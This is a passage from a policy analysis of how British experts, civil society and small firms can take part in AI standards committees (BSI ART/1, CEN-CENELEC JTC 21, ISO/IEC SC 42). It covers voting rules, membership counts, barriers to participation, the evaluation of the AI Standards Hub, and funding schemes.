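Suppose all 34 members vote under CEN's rules, and only the UK, Germany and Türkiye oppose a draft. Those three have about 38 per cent of the members' combined population, so the draft fails among the full membership. In the EEA count, Germany is the only opponent and countries with about 82 per cent of the EEA population are in favour, so the draft still becomes a European standard. BSI wouldn't have to adopt it, because it voted against and only the EEA count succeeded. If both counts had succeeded, BSI would have to publish the standard despite its vote.

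The UK has slightly more power over standards that the Commission hasn't requested. Approval by the full membership is enough for these, so a British vote can help pass a draft that the EEA members would not have passed alone, but it can't block one that they support.

British participants in JTC 21 should therefore concentrate on drafting and on enquiry comments. JTC 21 has to decide how to handle each comment, and if it meets to resolve them, it should make it as easy as possible for commenters to take part. A good technical argument from a British expert can change the text at that point, whatever the weight of the UK's vote.

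### Choosing one project

Besides its international and European work, ART/1 produces its own national standards. In June 2026, BSI's public page for the committee, *ART/1*, listed 110 items in progress, 45 published and 12 withdrawn. If the committee met four times a year and divided the current work equally, each meeting would cover more than 27 items, which is more than any volunteer can follow properly.

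The figures need some care. One item in progress, on AI system logging, has a proposal date of April 2023 and may have stalled or continued under another entry. The withdrawn items are probably not failures. European editions most likely replaced the British ones, including the British edition of ISO/IEC 42001, which BSI withdrew on 25 March 2026. BSI gives no reason on the page, but its 2023 plans already listed European editions of that standard and of several others on the withdrawn list.

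A newcomer should first look for a subject where they have evidence the committee probably lacks, such as test results, records of failures or user complaints. The project's stage matters almost as much. In June, ISO/IEC TS 25568, guidance on addressing risks in generative AI, had only just reached drafting. Drafting of TS 25570, on assessing the reliability of AI systems, was due to begin on 27 October. Either would have been a better choice than TS 42119-3, on verification and validation, which had already reached approval. These dates may have changed since.

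It also helps to check the type of document. A technical report only gives information and sets no requirements for companies to meet, so someone who wants to change what companies do should choose a standard or a technical specification. Someone whose main concern is the AI Act should choose a JTC 21 project, while in SC 42 the UK's vote counts the same as any other country's.

Before applying, it is worth asking BSI's committee manager when the next draft is due and whether the UK already has an expert on the project. Under the new rules, every active ISO project must belong to a working group by April 2027, or ISO will cancel it. The manager should therefore be able to say which group is writing the text and whether it needs another British expert.

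## What keeps people out, and what has been tried

Rhode complained at the IGF that acronyms and numbers make the field "quite impenetrable", and nobody who answered her question to the audience had helped to write a standard. One early-morning audience is weak evidence, but *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) had reported three months earlier that Hub users also found standards work "impenetrable". One user from civil society said that standards bodies gave newcomers no help with "very boring documents". BSI offers introductory training to committee members, but this doesn't help people who give up before applying.

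Other speakers at Rhode's session described more barriers, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Florian Ostmann said that the Hub's founders had held roundtables and surveys before the launch. Every group they consulted thought AI standards were important but had given them much less thought than that implied. Ostmann listed four obstacles:

- Information: people couldn't easily find out which standards existed or were on the way, or which of them mattered to their own work.
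- Skills: they had to understand the process, and also know enough about good AI practice to have something to contribute.
- Employers' support: standards work takes time, and staff had to persuade their organisation that it deserved some of theirs.
- Strategic direction: with so many standards in development, people couldn't tell which were most important or where the gaps were.

Nikita Bhangu, head of digital standards policy at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), talked mainly about a lack of staff. Most British technology companies are small or medium-sized, and many have no regulatory team or standards expert. Civil society groups have the same problem, and so did Bhangu's department, which had a "very, very small technical team". Regulators had told the Hub that they lacked the time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough.

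Holly Hamblett spoke from the audience for Consumers International, which has about 200 member groups in around 100 countries. She said that industry and technical specialists dominate standards work and consumer groups are often unwelcome, so committees tend to think of consumers last. Many groups are also underfunded, and some know consumer protection well but not AI. But they handle complaints and test products, which gives them evidence a committee of developers probably lacks.

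Aurelie Jacquet, who chaired Australia's AI standards committee, added that a standard is hard to understand for anyone who missed the discussions behind it. Australian experts had started writing background papers for this reason.

The UK schemes with published results have dealt mostly with information and skills, the two easiest obstacles to remove. A website can explain acronyms and list drafts, and a course can teach the process, but neither gives charity workers time to take part or makes a committee take an unfamiliar objection seriously.

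### Who sits on the committees

ART/1 has been counted twice. Jones and Tan's figures for 2023 came from inside BSI. The other count is in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that later complained to the European Ombudsman about AI standards. The group used membership details that a few national bodies publish. JTC 21 publishes no membership list, so the group searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part.

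| Committee | Count | People | Companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART/1 | Jones and Tan, BSI's figures | 118 | 18% large, 14% small and medium-sized | 24% | 4% (non-profits) |
| ART/1 | Corporate Europe Observatory, published membership | 89 | Over half | About 20% | 2 people |
| JTC 21 | Corporate Europe Observatory, mainly LinkedIn | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16% | 9% |

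The ART/1 counts use different categories, and neither is recent. Both show that academics are well represented and that civil society barely is, with about five people (4 per cent of 118). Corporate Europe Observatory found that large companies, including Amazon, Google, Huawei, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, made up a quarter of the committee. In the French and Dutch AI committees, too, more than half the members came from industry.

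The JTC 21 count is less reliable. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the group's search missed many of them. Consultants may be overrepresented among those it found, because they have a commercial reason to mention their membership on LinkedIn, though the group saw no reason to expect bias in who advertises it.

The European Commission later gave the Ombudsman a figure that seems to contradict this count. The Commission had no official statistics, but it cited a March 2025 questionnaire from a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had told the campaigners that industry was still in the majority.

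The definitions could explain the difference. Of the 143 people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 54 worked for corporations and another 24 worked for consultancies. If the consultants had called themselves independents, 62 per cent of the list would have counted as non-industry. Outsiders can't check this, because the results are on a closed platform.

There is even less data on who takes part in SC 42. The most recent figures on ISO and IEC participants that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found were from a 2004 study of ISO, long before SC 42 existed. In that study, industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. The group did find that, in January 2025, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups.

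### From a seat to a change in the text

Membership figures are a poor guide to who writes a standard. An anonymous officer on one national AI committee, who didn't name the country, told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five did the writing. If ART/1 is similar, a newcomer who drafts text could have more influence than a dozen members who rarely attend.

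Drafting often begins with a call for contributions, which favours anyone who already has a text to offer. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standards work, said companies submit their internal policies and so frame the discussion. Few charities have an AI risk policy ready to submit. One expert from a non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

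Civil society groups can also miss the stage when the main decisions are made. Many European drafts start from SC 42 texts, but a group accredited at JTC 21 has no automatic right to attend SC 42.

The definition of risk shows how this can affect a standard. SC 42 used ISO's definition, which covers risk to an organisation and its objectives. According to an expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21, a company could have used that definition to weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit. Nobody in SC 42 objected until JTC 21 considered the definition in connection with the AI Act. The Commission then judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because of how it treats risk. A more varied SC 42 might still have kept the definition, but a human rights specialist would probably have questioned it.

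Even a few representatives can have influence when they have time to participate. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded body that represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management. The consumer body ANEC has experts in all the JTC 21 working groups. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, though this is their own assessment.

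The campaigners want the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients, under rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would shut out the companies that build AI. That is a good reason not to require the same declaration here, but it doesn't explain why consultants couldn't name their clients. On disclosing who belongs to the committees, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

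The academics Yeung and Shaw argue that the Commission, rather than the standards committees, should write "common specifications" for digital products that provoke serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do this for the AI Act but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

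### What the evaluation of the AI Standards Hub measured

The AI Standards Hub is the UK's main attempt to widen participation. DSIT put about £1.3 million into the Hub's pilot phase, which ran from October 2022 to March 2023, and commissioned an evaluation of it. The evaluation, by Taylor and colleagues at the consultancy Oxford Information Labs, drew on a survey of Hub users, 16 interviews, questionnaires for DSIT and the Hub's partners, and the partners' own monitoring reports. DSIT carried out the survey and interviews itself, so respondents were giving their views of the Hub to its funder.

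By the end of the pilot, people had opened 869 accounts on the Hub's website, but only 29 of them, about 3 per cent, answered the survey. The evaluation's headline figure was that nearly 70 per cent of respondents agreed the Hub was helping the UK AI community to influence and engage with standards. Only 25 people answered that question: 17 agreed (68 per cent), five were neutral and three disagreed.

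The scoring was also generous. On a similar question, scored from 1 to 10, the evaluators counted 6 and above as positive and 5 as neutral, although 5 is below the midpoint. They warned that the sample was small and that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply.

Even with a larger sample, these figures would mostly measure awareness. Anyone can open an account without reading a draft standard. Survey respondents were asked for an opinion about the UK AI community as a whole, so they could agree without having commented on a draft or applied to a committee. Bhangu told the IGF that 70 per cent of respondents had found the Hub was "inspiring and motivating them to get more involved", which appears to be a stronger claim than their answers support.

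Some of the Hub's other results come closer to committee work. The Hub recommended that people comment on four open drafts, and its users clicked through to BSI's drafts 793 times. It ran a workshop to inform ISO/IEC work on transparent and explainable AI. Its forum for regulators grew from 21 to 71 people, who came from 25 regulatory bodies. But clicking through to a draft doesn't mean that someone commented on it, and the evaluation's chapter on impact doesn't give the number of comments submitted or of new ART/1 members.

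Six months was too short to show an effect on a published standard. The evaluation does indicate that users liked the database, the training and the chance to meet other people in the field. These are useful responses to the first two of Ostmann's obstacles.

Users also asked for more guidance on how standards processes work. The Hub's partners suggested a fellowship programme for people who want to help develop standards, which could do more than another course to address the shortage of time. The partners said that uncertain funding made it hard to set long-term goals, while DSIT wanted the Hub to find other sources of income. DSIT was still funding the Hub two years later, according to BSI's *Practical progress with AI* (2025).

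### Help for consumers and small firms

BSI's Consumer and Public Interest Network is more closely involved in drafting than the Hub, because its members sit on BSI's committees. This directly addresses Hamblett's complaint that consumer groups can't get into the meetings. How much the network can achieve on AI depends on how many people it can spare. Even if both civil society members in the 2025 count of ART/1 came from the network, they could follow only a small part of the committee's work.

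The BridgeAI programme encourages the use of AI in construction, transport, agriculture and the creative industries. BSI, its standards partner, has researched the problems small firms have in adopting AI and offers them webinars, training and a "standards community" of more than 400 members.

BSI's account gives the size of this community, but not how many of its members have commented on a draft or joined a committee. The programme's main purpose is to help firms develop and adopt AI, so it would be unfair to judge it only by recruits to ART/1. A firm that has tried to apply a standard can say which clauses don't work, but someone has to ask it and pass the answer to a committee.

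### Paying for time and travel

The most direct help came from the Australian government. Jacquet told the IGF session that it supported volunteers from non-profits and small businesses so they could travel to SC 42's meetings. She said this support and cooperation with other small countries allowed a small delegation to take part. In Europe, experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels.

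The EU pays organisations instead. Four bodies receive grants to represent interests that standards committees tend to neglect. The European Commission gives these annual averages, which cover all their standards work and not only AI:

- Small Business Standards: €1.65 million
- ANEC, for consumers: €1.37 million
- ECOS, for the environment: €833,000
- The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), for workers: €366,000

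This is the best evidence that paying for people's time works, since three of the four bodies are active in JTC 21 and two of them lead groups there. More money doesn't always bring more involvement, though. ECOS gets more than twice as much as ETUC but mostly monitors the AI work, while ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins technical discussions. As an environmental group, ECOS may have more urgent standards to work on.

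The grants have limits as well. The four bodies have no vote in JTC 21 and still find it hard to contribute to international standards. They also say that patchy participation at national level weakens their influence in Europe. Supporting public-interest members of a national committee such as ART/1 would therefore complement the European grants.

### The UK's digital standards strategy

The UK government could provide this kind of support under its strategy for 2026 to 2030, which includes plans for grant schemes, mentoring, secondments and training to develop people's ability to take part. Grants and secondments would help with Ostmann's third obstacle, because an employer is more likely to release someone if another organisation covers part of the cost.

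The strategy has no budget or numerical targets for any of this, so it is too early to call it a remedy. Its priorities may also favour companies. The government wants to focus on technologies that are strategically important, carry the highest risk or offer strong economic growth, and to promote an approach that is "inclusive" and "industry-led". A start-up that sells AI testing tools fits those aims easily, while a charity that helps people challenge automated benefit decisions would have to justify its place on the grounds of risk.

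The most promising commitments are to monitor UK participation and report publicly on progress each year. JTC 21's inclusiveness task group has tried something similar. It planned indicators to help working groups check their own practice, according to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), and sent out its questionnaire the following year. But the results are on a closed platform, so the public can't use them to judge whether participation is improving.

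The UK could avoid that mistake by publishing how many people from small firms and civil society join ART/1 each year, and how many are still active a year later. Finding out whether they changed anything would take more work, but BSI could use SC 42's responses to comments to trace which of the UK's accepted comments came from new members.
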